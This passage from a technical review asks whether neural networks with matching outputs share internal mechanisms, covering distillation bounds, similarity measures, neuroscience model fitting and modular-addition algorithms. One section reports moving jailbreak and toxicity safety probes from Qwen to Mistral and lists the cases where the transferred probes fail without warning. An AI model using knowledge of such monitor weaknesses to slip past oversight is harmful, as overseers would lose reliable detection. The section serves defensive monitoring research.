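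A small KL divergence does imply close scores if no probability is near zero. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that if every probability is at least τ in both models, the squared distance between the scores is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million, and the bound allows a squared distance of more than 2,000 even when the divergence is only 0.0001. They also show that no proof could improve the bound's dependence on τ by much.

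Nielsen and colleagues tested the consequences for distillation on artificial images of birds, each labelled with a species and an attribute such as the colour of its crest. The teachers learned both labels. The students then learned to match the teacher's outputs by minimising either the KL divergence or the absolute or squared differences between the scores. Finally, they fitted linear probes for the 33 attributes to each network's last layer.

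| Network | Species accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean CCA correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student, KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student, absolute differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student, squared differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 3%. A linear probe could recover almost nothing about the attributes from the KL students, even though they were slightly better than their teachers at naming species. Their species accuracy alone would have given no reason to suspect this.

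The students that matched scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from a better fit rather than from the training objective itself. The pattern was similar but weaker on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, where the mean correlation rose from 0.52 to about 0.77. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested language models. They also point out that a teacher's scores for very unlikely outputs may be mostly noise, in which case a student that matches them learns the noise too.

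### Which representations reflect the task?

For a two-layer linear network, we can describe every representation that fits a given task. Any invertible matrix A can transform the hidden vectors without changing the output, as long as the second layer undoes it. If the weight matrices W₁ and W₂ are both the identity, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perpendicular hidden vectors. Applying an A with rows (1, 3) and (0, 1) changes these vectors to (1, 0) and (3, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.95. The network still returns its input, but judging by the hidden vectors, two inputs that seemed unrelated now seem nearly the same.

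A hidden layer wider than the task requires allows even more variation in the internal representation. It can also carry features of the input that are irrelevant to the answer, provided the second layer cancels them out or gives them zero weight. Braun and colleagues divide the weight settings that fit the training data into four types and work out which patterns of similarity between hidden vectors each type allows.

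| Type of solution | What it minimises | Similarities between hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing beyond the training error | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The size of the product W₂W₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Squared hidden activations plus squared second-layer weights | Unique |
| Minimum weight-norm | All squared weights | Unique |

For the last two types, the training data alone determine the similarities between hidden vectors, and Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific. When a network had to place items in a hierarchy, the minimum representation-norm solutions gave similar hidden vectors to items that were close in the hierarchy. In the minimum weight-norm solutions, the hidden vectors reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. The first two types allow task-agnostic representations,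 whose similarities depend on an arbitrary choice of weights.

A network with one hidden neuron shows why keeping weights small limits which hidden representations can produce the same output. To compute 4x, the network's two weights only need to have a product of 4, so the hidden activation could be any nonzero multiple of x. But the sum of the squared weights is smallest when both are 2 or both are −2. The hidden activation must then be 2x or −2x, and either way the product of the activations for two inputs is the same.

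Braun and colleagues also asked whether noise would favour task-specific representations. Noise in the input does not: in the one-neuron example, an error of δ in x changes the output by 4δ for any two weights whose product is 4. Noise in the weights does favour them. If both weights receive independent noise of variance s², the variance of the output at x = 1 is about 8s² when the weights are 2 and 2, but about 64s² when they are 8 and 0.5. In general, the solutions that best withstand noise in the weights are those with the minimum representation-norm. Requiring good performance on new data does not favour task-specific representations.

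These results suggest one reason why separately trained networks often have similar representations. Training methods that favour small weights or robustness to changes in the weights could push networks towards the same solution, even though the task allows many others.

Braun and colleagues found that the hidden representations of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons were similarly free to vary. After training the network on handwritten digits, they altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same. They also used weight symmetries, such as duplicating neurons, to change the similarities between hidden vectors without changing the network's output for any input. The altered networks were again no worse on new images, but most were more sensitive to noise in the weights.

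### What similarity scores measure

Researchers often compare two networks using a single similarity score, whose meaning depends on which differences the measure ignores. CCA ignores any invertible linear transformation, so it would treat the two versions of the identity network as equivalent. Representational similarity analysis compares the pairwise similarities between items in one network with those in the other. Like centred kernel alignment, another popular measure, it ignores rotations, reflections and changes of overall scale, but not stretching in one direction, so it would detect the change from 0 to 0.95.

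For the last layer of a language model, CCA comes closer to ignoring only the differences that don't affect the outputs, because the linear-head theorem allows any invertible G. But it still ignores slightly too much. If two models have the same last-layer vectors but one's readout matrix is the negative of the other's, they rank the tokens in opposite orders, yet CCA gives a perfect score for both the last-layer vectors and the readout vectors. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) avoid this with a measure that requires a single matrix to account for both sets of vectors.

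Braun and colleagues tested how well such scores reflect function by moving linear networks at random among weight settings that fit their task. Linear predictivity, a common score, measures how well a linear regression can predict one network's activations from another's. It depended more on the types of solution than on whether the two networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic representations carry extra information about the input, so they predicted other networks' activations well even when the functions differed. Task-specific representations predicted task-agnostic ones poorly even when the functions were the same. Scores from representational similarity analysis drifted unpredictably whenever one of the representations was task-agnostic. Unless we know what kind of solution training found, these scores are therefore weak evidence about whether two networks compute the same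 function.

### Moving safety probes between language models

For a safety tester, a more direct test is whether a probe built for one model works on another. Lee and Kondor trained 11 linear probes on Alibaba's language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and transferred them to Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-Instruct. They gave both models the same unlabelled texts and fitted a regression that predicts, from Mistral's activations, the part of Qwen's activations that the probes use. They could then apply the probes to Mistral without labelled examples for it.

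The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for the five main probes. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two controls are a network with Qwen's architecture and random weights, and a classifier trained with labels whose only input is which words and word pairs a text contains.

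| Property | Qwen | Transferred to Mistral | Transferred to random network | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 | 0.834 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 | 0.903 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 | 0.874 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 | – |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 | 0.981 |

The sentiment probe worked almost as well after the transfer, but the probe for jailbreaking (attempts to get around a model's safety training) lost most of its usefulness. The words-only classifier, which ignores Mistral's activations, beat the transferred probes on jailbreaking and moderation. The transferred probes still had some practical use. When Lee and Kondor used them to choose the safest of eight sampled answers, Mistral complied with 58% of harmful prompts, down from 74%.

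The linear-head theorem does not explain these results, because the two models have different outputs and different widths, and Lee and Kondor took the activations from three quarters of the way through each network. The choice of layer made a large difference. Averaged over the five properties, the AUROC on Mistral was between 0.91 and 0.93 for probes from Qwen's last layer but about 0.6 for probes from a quarter of the way through.

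The method can also fail for properties that the probes do not cover. When Lee and Kondor removed the sentiment probe from a set of 13 and transferred it using only the directions covered by the other 12, its AUROC on Mistral was 0.488, no better than guessing. As a warning sign that needs no labels, they propose a low share of the probe's squared length within the directions the other probes cover. For sentiment, this share was 0.3%. But the sign is unreliable, since the probe for privacy violations had a larger share than the jailbreaking probe (21% against 16%), yet its AUROC fell to 0.470 while the jailbreaking probe's reached 0.927.

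An alternative method predicts all of Qwen's activations instead of only the part that the probes use. In another test, this raised the AUROC of a privacy probe outside the set from 0.677 to 0.929. Lee and Kondor still prefer the restricted method, because its drop in accuracy shows that the set does not cover the property. Among 21 properties, they count five "silent failures", for which the full method worked on all three target models although the share was below 5%. The name is misleading, since these probes did work, but there was no reason to trust them before checking them against labelled examples.

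The texts used to align the models also matter. Lee and Kondor transferred probes from Qwen-7B to a smaller Qwen model. When they aligned the two models using only film reviews, the sentiment probe scored 0.966, but the toxicity probe scored only 0.596 and the jailbreaking probe 0.523. With a mixture that included safety-related texts, the latter two scores rose to 0.905 and 0.942. The texts need no labels, but they have to activate the directions that a probe uses. This is a problem for a tester who is looking for a rare ability and doesn't know what triggers it.

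## Does measuring part of the inside settle the mechanism?

Neuroscientists often know more about a circuit than its inputs and outputs, because they can record some of its neurons directly. Many train a recurrent neural network, whose units feed their activity back to one another over time, to reproduce the recorded activity. They then study the trained network in place of the brain, because they can read all its weights and start it from any state.

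Requiring the student to reproduce part of what happens inside is a stricter test than matching outputs alone. In the XOR example, recording one inner wire on the four inputs would distinguish the exclusion circuit from the case circuit, since no inner wire of one has the same values as an inner wire of the other. But each of those circuits has only two inner wires. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) cites an estimate of 35 million neurons for the first visual area of the primate cortex, while recordings of single neurons usually cover a few hundred sites.

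### Two ways to hold a memory

Much of this research looks for attractors, which are states, or sets of states, to which a system returns after a small push. A pendulum hanging at rest is at a point attractor. In a line attractor, the stable states form a continuous line. A push across the line dies away, but a push along it moves the system to a new state, where it stays. The position on the line can therefore store a number. Neuroscientists have proposed line attractors as the basis of working memory, decision-making and aggression.

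Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested whether fitted networks identify attractors correctly. They used artificial teachers, so they knew the true mechanism. Two teachers performed the same task, which was to add up an input signal over time and remember the total. Both obeyed the equation

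τ dz/dt = −z + Jz + bu

Here z lists each neuron's activity, J contains the weights between the neurons, u is the input, b sets how strongly the input drives each neuron, and τ is the time constant with which an isolated neuron's activity fades.

One teacher was a line attractor, in which a single pattern of activity excites itself. A pattern with eigenvalue λ in J fades with a time constant of τ/(1 − λ), which is τ when λ = 0 and 100τ when λ = 0.99. When λ = 1, the pattern never fades. The other teacher was a feedforward chain, in which each pattern excites the next and none excites itself, so every eigenvalue of J is 0. The chain holds a signal only while the signal travels along it, which takes about Dτ for a chain of D steps.

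The difference matters for predicting how the circuit responds to damage or stimulation. A small error in the weights can ruin a line attractor's memory, but a chain is more robust to such errors. Extra activity along a line attractor persists, whereas in a chain it travels to the far end and disappears.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of each teacher's neurons and fitted a linear student with five internal variables to each set of recordings. Both students reproduced the recordings very well. To look for a line attractor, Qian and colleagues scored each student by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between its two longest time constants. Earlier researchers had used this score and treated any value above 1 as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both students scored above 6, so their slowest pattern lasted more than 64 times as long as the next slowest. That result was right for the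 line attractor teacher but wrong for the chain, which has no slow pattern.

### Why missing neurons look like memory

A student with only a few variables can form only a short chain, which cannot hold a long memory. It can therefore reproduce slow activity only by giving some pattern a large eigenvalue, which amounts to a line attractor.

Qian and colleagues made this precise for teachers driven by random noise and students with unlimited recording time. Suppose the student is fitted to only the last d neurons of a long chain, so the earliest recorded neuron gets its input from an unrecorded one. As the chain gets longer, the student's weights approach those of a d-neuron chain whose first neuron also excites itself with a weight of 1. The teacher's slow activity arrives from upstream, whereas the student produces it through this self-excitation.

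When d = 1, the student sees only the last neuron. Qian and colleagues' formula then gives this neuron a time constant of about 11τ if the chain has 100 neurons and about 113τ if it has 10,000. The true value is τ in both cases.

The opposite mistake, missing a line attractor that the teacher has, is less likely. If J is symmetric, the student's slowest pattern never lasts longer than the teacher's, and a teacher close enough to a perfect line attractor produces a student that is one too. So finding a line attractor in a fitted network is weak evidence that the circuit has one, because a chain could have given the same result. Failing to find one would be stronger evidence that the circuit lacks one.

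Qian and colleagues found a similar problem with linear teachers that had low-rank weights, meaning that J is a sum of a few simple patterns of connection. Neuroscientists often use such networks as models of the cortex. The teachers' eigenvalues were again all zero, but students trained on 5% of the neurons had a false line attractor when the rank was 2 and a false plane of nearly stable states when it was 3. With a tanh activation function, students trained on 5% or 10% of the neurons produced false limit cycles, or self-sustaining oscillations.

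Four different fitting methods produced false limit cycles, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that the fitted mechanism is correct. Adding neurons to the student to stand in for the unrecorded ones did not solve the problem either. Researchers often choose the smallest number of internal variables that explains most of the variation in the recordings, which probably makes the problem worse because small models tend to produce attractors.

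Errors can come from limited recordings as well as from fitting methods. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) considers an idealised investigator who knows the true equations and the weights of the recorded neurons. Even this investigator's reconstruction of the circuit's dynamics can be far from the truth if the recordings cover very few neurons.

### Complete recordings and wiring diagrams

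Recording every neuron removes this problem, but the weights can remain uncertain if the experiment covers only a few conditions. Biswas and Fitzgerald (2020), in *Geometric framework to predict structure from function in neural networks*, give an example with two input neurons and one output neuron computing y = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Suppose the output is 1 for the input (1, 1) and 0 for the input (1, −1). The first observation means w₁ + w₂ = 1. The second means only that w₁ − w₂ is not positive, because ReLU turns every negative sum into 0. Together, they require w₂ to be at least 0.5, so the connection from x₂ must exist and be excitatory. But w₁ could be 0.5, 0 or −3. Without the ReLU, the same two observations would fix both weights at 0.5.

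In an animal, some of the missing information can come from a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map usually leaves open how strong the connections are, and it may not show which excite and which inhibit. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) tested how much a connectome helps, using a simulated zebrafish larva that swims in response to moving patterns. They recorded all 36 units of the circuit they wanted to model. A language model then wrote and revised hundreds of candidate programs to predict the activity, in a search that favoured those with the lowest error.

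The best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods on the three kinds of visual motion used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply on a fourth kind. Its mechanism was also wrong. In the simulated fish, a group of neurons called the late pretectum responds to input from the early pretectum. The program instead relied on nonexistent connections within the late pretectum, so it used memory instead of sensory input.

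Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a description of the circuit's organisation, including which connections exist but not their strengths or signs. The best program predicted the fourth kind of motion much better. It also recovered which connections between the two groups excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths, and its error in estimating the effective connections was more than 30 times smaller. A wiring diagram can therefore resolve much of the ambiguity. However, the recordings were complete and free of measurement noise, so the experiment does not show how much a wiring diagram would help with noisy recordings of 5% of the neurons.

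In another test, Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit equations without the sensory input. The predicted activity decayed to rest, and the predictions were less accurate than a naive forecast based on the average of recent activity. An investigator who had not recorded the input and ranked models by error would have rejected the correct one.

A more direct check is to stimulate or silence neurons and see whether the fitted network predicts the result. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, did this with two simulated circuits of 500 neurons, one feedforward and one recurrent. They recorded every neuron and fitted networks that began with connections between all pairs, so the initial connections did not indicate which circuit was which. Networks with realistic biological constraints predicted the effects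 of perturbations better than standard recurrent networks did. As in the zebrafish simulation, knowledge from outside the recordings improved predictions for conditions that the recordings did not cover.

### Can a similarity score pick out the right network?

Many neuroscientists compare models of vision by how well each model's activations predict recordings from the brain. Han and colleagues found that very different architectures get almost the same scores on recordings from monkeys. This could mean that the models are equally good or that the scores cannot distinguish them. To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network and checked whether they could identify its architecture from the scores.

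The conditions were unusually favourable. The six candidates included the correct architecture, trained on the same data from a different random start in nearly every case. There was no noise, and the scores used 3,000 units from each layer of the target, a much larger share than a typical brain recording covers. With linear regression, the correct architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored higher for several layers of three of the targets. For example, the recurrent network CORnet-S scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, which is purely feedforward. A neuroscientist who made the same comparison with a brain would have wrongly concluded that it had recurrent connections.

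Centred kernel alignment, one of the similarity measures from the previous section, ranked the correct architecture first every time, though sometimes by a small margin. The margin grew when Han and colleagues used every unit in the target layer. Natural images also separated the candidates better than images of texture and noise.

In practice, no candidate has exactly the brain's architecture, so researchers ask about broad features. Han and colleagues excluded the exact match from the candidates and tried to tell whether a target used attention or convolution, which applies the same local filter across an image. They compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers. Centred kernel alignment showed no significant difference between the two groups for seven layers of one convolutional target and seven layers of a transformer target. Regression also failed to distinguish the groups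 on some layers of every target.

Scores may not be able to rise enough to settle the mechanism. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkey recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from different initial weights. A model with exactly the right architecture might therefore not score much higher than its rivals.

Han and colleagues showed that scores can mislead, and Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024) identified one reason in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*. They trained two-layer linear networks and varied the size of the random initial weights. Networks that had learned the same task could look similar or different depending on that size. Among wide networks that had learned different tasks, those with small initial weights looked different and those with large ones looked similar. When the initial weights are large,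 training barely changes the hidden layer, so it still reflects similarities between the inputs instead of the demands of the task. The result of the comparison then depends more on how training began than on what the networks compute. Similar effects appeared in deeper tanh networks trained on XOR.

### Differences that appear only in later learning

Two networks can match in every output and in the activity of every neuron, yet behave differently after more training. For example, suppose two networks each have one input x and two linear hidden neurons with incoming weights (1, 0), so the hidden activity is (x, 0). The plain network has outgoing weights (1, 0), and the primed network has outgoing weights (1, 3). The second neuron's activity is zero for every input, so its outgoing weight has no effect and both networks output x.

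Suppose we now train both networks to output 2x, taking one step of gradient descent on the squared error at x = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01. Each incoming weight changes in proportion to the same neuron's outgoing weight, so the second neuron starts to respond in the primed network but not in the plain one. After this step, the plain network outputs 1.04x and the primed network outputs 1.22x. Recording every neuron before this step would not have revealed the difference, but switching on the silent neuron by hand would have.

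*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) studies recurrent networks with four weight vectors: one for the input, one for the output, and two whose product gives the recurrent weights. If the neurons are linear, four of the six dot products between these vectors determine the network's output for every input. The other two dot products and the vectors' four squared lengths don't affect the output, but they do affect learning. Recordings of individual neurons could reveal some of these six hidden quantities, such as the length of the input vector, but not others, such as the length of the output vector.

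Ger and Barak built two networks that had the same four dot products but differed in some of the other quantities. The networks' outputs were identical, even with noise added to the input. When Ger and Barak trained both on the same new task, only one network's loss plateaued for a while.

The hidden quantities can also preserve information about past training. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of identical nonlinear networks. One network in each pair first learned to store a single bit, while the other learned to add up a stimulus. Both then learned to imitate the same teacher. With a little noise added to the measurements, a classifier could still identify which task a network had learned first from the quantities that do not affect the output, but it performed at chance when given the quantities that do.

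This does not always happen. When linear networks used gradient descent with very small steps to learn one task, then another, then the first again, the hidden quantities returned to their original values. Adding noise to the training targets or using the Adam algorithm prevented this return. The theory covers only networks with the simplest kind of recurrent weights, so we can't tell from it how large such effects are in language models.

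Two models that match now may not match after further training. If engineers fine-tune a teacher and its student on the same new data, the two may learn at different speeds and end up behaving differently on inputs that the data do not cover. Tests run before the fine-tuning would not rule this out.

Ger and Barak suggest using learning as a probe, since networks that learn differently must differ inside. But networks can differ inside and still share a mechanism. For example, a one-neuron network with weights 2 and 2 computes 4x in the same way as one with weights 8 and 0.5, yet a small training step changes the second network's output about eight times as much.

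## Do networks trained on the same task learn the same algorithm?

Two networks can differ in every weight and still use the same algorithm. Researchers have looked for shared algorithms most thoroughly in networks trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), because 14 hours is one full turn plus 2. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and their internal calculations are regular enough to write down as formulas.

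*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that networks can learn from the same training data. Neel Nanda and colleagues had already found the Clock algorithm in a transformer, but the Pizza algorithm was new.

### Adding angles or averaging points

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbours are 30° apart, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Their coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0).

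The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates to work with, so it uses the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum:

- cos(240° + 180°) = (−0.5) × (−1) − (−0.87) × 0 = 0.5
- sin(240° + 180°) = (−0.87) × (−1) + (−0.5) × 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°. These formulas multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other, which an attention head can do but a ReLU layer cannot do directly.

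The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The midpoint of 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), at an angle of 210°. The midpoint of 0 and 2, which also add up to 2, is at 30°. All pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on this one line through the centre, so the network only needs to identify that line. Doubling the midpoint's angle does so, because twice 30° is 60° and twice 210° is 420°, which is the same angle as 60°.

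ReLU neurons can compute absolute values, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. For 8 and 6, this gives 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32 as the first coordinate of the answer. The same calculation with the axes turned by 45° gives 0.61 as the second coordinate. The point (0.32, 0.61) is at about 63°, and the nearest number is 2.

The Pizza algorithm works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. 4 and 10 also add up to 2, but their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre too, although they add up to 8. Networks overcome this problem by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition mod 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite but many nearly are. When they restricted a Pizza network to one of its six circles, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33%.

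### Telling the algorithms apart

Both algorithms give the right answers, but they differ in how strongly they favour them. In the Pizza algorithm, the right answer's score is proportional to the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is 0.87 for the inputs 8 and 6, and 0 for 4 and 10. In the Clock algorithm, the score is the same for every pair. Zhong and colleagues therefore measured what they call distance irrelevance, which is near 0 if the gap between the two inputs accounts for almost all the variation in the right answer's score, and near 1 if it accounts for almost none.

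The second measurement, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in each input's embedding, the vector that represents that input. The Clock algorithm multiplies the embeddings, so the gradient for one input depends on the other input's embedding. For 8 and 6, the two gradients are 60° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.5. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the embeddings, so the two gradients are identical.

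| | Network with constant attention (Pizza) | Network with learned attention (Clock) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99% | 33% |

Zhong and colleagues also compared the constant-attention network's scores with each algorithm's formula, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%.

Measuring distance irrelevance requires only the output scores, so a tester who sees the scores can distinguish these two networks without looking inside, even though their answers are the same. Similarly, a student that matches a Pizza teacher's scores has to reproduce their dependence on the gap, whereas a student trained only on the answers does not have to.

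Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one algorithm to the other by changing the attention rate, which sets how much of the learned attention a network keeps. At a rate of 1 the network is an ordinary transformer, and at 0 its attention is constant. Low rates produced Pizza networks and high rates Clock networks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was at a higher rate in wider networks. They suggest this is because extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, which still produces a single number for each pair of positions.

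These two algorithms cover only some of the networks. About a third of the one-layer transformers (34%) arranged the numbers in circles, as did between 6% and 12% of the transformers with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line, but Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later work.

### The dispute over shuffles

The universality hypothesis says that networks trained on similar tasks form similar circuits. In 2023, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed a version of it for all finite groups, which are finite sets of operations that can be combined and undone. One example is addition mod 12. Another is the set of 120 ways to shuffle five cards. In that case, the network is given two shuffles and has to predict the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that networks represent each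 shuffle as a matrix, multiply the two matrices and compare the product with each possible answer.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number. They proposed instead that the network sorts shuffles into cosets, which here are sets of shuffles that agree about one card or one position. This explanation fitted most of the earlier evidence equally well.

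For example, suppose a neuron tests whether two shuffles together take the card in position 1 to position 4. The first shuffle contributes a number that depends only on where it puts that card. The second contributes a number of the opposite sign that depends only on which position it moves to position 4. If the two positions match, the numbers cancel and the neuron stays off. Otherwise, the neuron can switch on and lower the score of every answer that takes the card from position 1 to position 4. Together, many such neurons can eliminate all the wrong answers.

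Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both explanations were incomplete. They found that the matrices in Chughtai and colleagues' account rearrange a small set of vectors, five in the main case, and that the network has a neuron for each of the 25 pairs of these vectors. This explains both why the neurons' weights fit the matrix pattern and why they are constant on cosets. It also explains why networks learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix more often than another, since the less common kind needs at least ten vectors, and so 100 neurons instead of 25.

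To test the explanations, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that use an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. The minimum proved from the coset explanation was 0% for each of 100 trained networks, while the minimum proved from their own explanation was at least 95% for 45 of them. A minimum of 0% does not show that an explanation is false, because the program assumes the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their own explanation had failed, they found that many did not match it. So although the networks shared an architecture and a task, only about half of them clearly used the circuit that Wu and colleagues describe.

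### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and coset circuits are versions of one procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a modular sum into smaller ones. For example, since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 8 + 6 (mod 12) from the remainders of 14 on division by 3 and by 4, which are both 2. Among the numbers from 0 to 11, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave a remainder of 2 on division by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 do so on division by 4. The only number on both lists is 2, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12).

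Each of these lists is a coset. A prime number such as 59 has no useful cosets, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks use approximate ones. In one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues found, adding 1 to a number moves it 17/59 of the way around, and 17 is called the circle's frequency. Adding 7 moves it 119/59 of the way around, which is two full turns plus 1/59 of a turn. The numbers 0, 7, 14 and 21 are therefore neighbours on this circle, and a neuron that responds strongly to 14 also responds to 7 and 21. McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours an approximate coset. The neurons for each frequency give high scores to numbers near the right answer on their circle, and only the right answer scores highly on all the circles.

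Modular addition takes few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that five random frequencies are enough for addition mod 59 to give the right answer a lead of at least 10% of its score, with a probability of at least 90%. Nine are enough for addition mod 5,900. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus for Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

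Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise in practice. In a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published, the combined inputs to all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency formed a two-dimensional disc, the shape produced by averaging points on a circle. The same disc appears in a Pizza network. Across hundreds of trained networks, those with learned attention were almost indistinguishable from those with constant attention by this kind of measurement.

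When a network received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together, it kept them separate in four dimensions, where they formed the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened version of this surface, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count the two as the same kind of representation.

Whether Clock and Pizza networks share an algorithm depends on how detailed a description one uses. There is good evidence that their first-layer neurons receive similar inputs, but Zhong and colleagues' measurements show that the two kinds of network have gradients with different symmetries.

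| What one compares | Do Clock and Pizza networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Frequencies | No, and neither do separate runs of one architecture |
| How the right answer's score depends on the inputs | No |
| Shape formed by the inputs to first-layer neurons | Very nearly |
| General procedure of combining approximate cosets | Yes |

The general procedure rules out some networks, such as one that had memorised every sum separately. But unlike the Pizza algorithm, it does not predict that a single circle gives a weaker score for 4 + 10 than for 8 + 6. You need the finer description to predict which sums will fail first when a network's activations become noisy.

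### Shared cores in transformers

Schiffman trained several transformers to predict a four-state random process. Their weights were almost unrelated, but in each transformer a three-dimensional part of the hidden state was enough for the task. Schiffman calls such a part an algorithmic core. To find it, Schiffman looks for directions in which the activations vary a lot and which also have a large effect on the output, then tests whether the network can do the task with only these directions and whether it fails without them.

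The cores of different networks were nearly perpendicular, at angles of 76° to 89°. Their overlap was about 0.03, where 1 means that they occupy the same subspace. This low overlap is weak evidence of a real difference. Two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space have an average overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05, so the result means only that each core's position is arbitrary.

Canonical correlation analysis ignores such differences in coordinates, and Schiffman reports a mean correlation of about 0.99 between the cores. The three correlations for each pair of networks were 0.999, 0.999 and between 0.93 and 0.96, so the average is closer to 0.98. The third correlation best distinguishes the cores from random subspaces. In a larger set of 12 networks, it was 0.95 for the cores but only 0.16 for random three-dimensional subspaces, whose first two correlations were 0.89 and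 0.65.

Schiffman also trained three transformers on addition mod 53. All of them learned to represent adding 1 as a set of rotations, but they used different frequencies. When training continued with a penalty on the squared weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the number of frequencies approached the maximum of 26. The penalty favours using more frequencies because spreading the same total strength across them reduces the sum of squares. One frequency with a strength of 1 adds 1 to the sum, while four equally useful frequencies with strengths of 1/4 add only 1/4 in total. The frequencies a network uses can therefore depend on how long it was trained, even if it made no errors for most of that time.

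Schiffman then looked for cores in six language models: GPT-2 (small, medium and large), LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. The largest has over 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The study covers two tasks.

The first is subject–verb agreement, which means choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject. In every model, a single direction in a late layer largely controlled the choice. Schiffman scored each model by how often it favoured plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one, so guessing would give 0.5. Keeping only this direction at that layer gave a score of at least 0.91, removing it gave at most 0.25, and reversing it gave at most 0.10. After "The key next to the cabinets", for example, the reversal cut the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised that of "are" from 6% to 75%. Prompts' positions along this direction correlated at 0.92 to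 0.97 between GPT-2 models and at 0.62 to 0.94 between models from different families.

The second task is to work out who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The core for this task has two parts, one at the repeated name and one at the end of the sentence, with 16 to 143 dimensions in total. Keeping only these parts preserved the right answer in over 99% of comparisons, and reversing either part usually produced the wrong name. Schiffman also fitted a linear rule to predict how altering the first part changes the second. A rule fitted to the same model explained 77% of this change on average, and one fitted to another model explained 60%.

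The second task provides stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than agreement does. Any model that gets agreement right has to represent whether the subject is singular or plural, and the direction was in a layer close to the output, where the linear-head theorem gives most reason to expect similarity. Finding the receiver takes several steps, and the linear rule describes how one of them leads to the next. But a core shows which information the network uses at a given point, and the earlier layers could have computed that information in different ways.

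### The same picture, built differently

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that have very similar outputs but very different internal organisation. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre as inputs and giving the pixel's colour as output. The picture therefore shows the network's behaviour on every input in its domain, and one can also draw each hidden neuron's activity as a picture.

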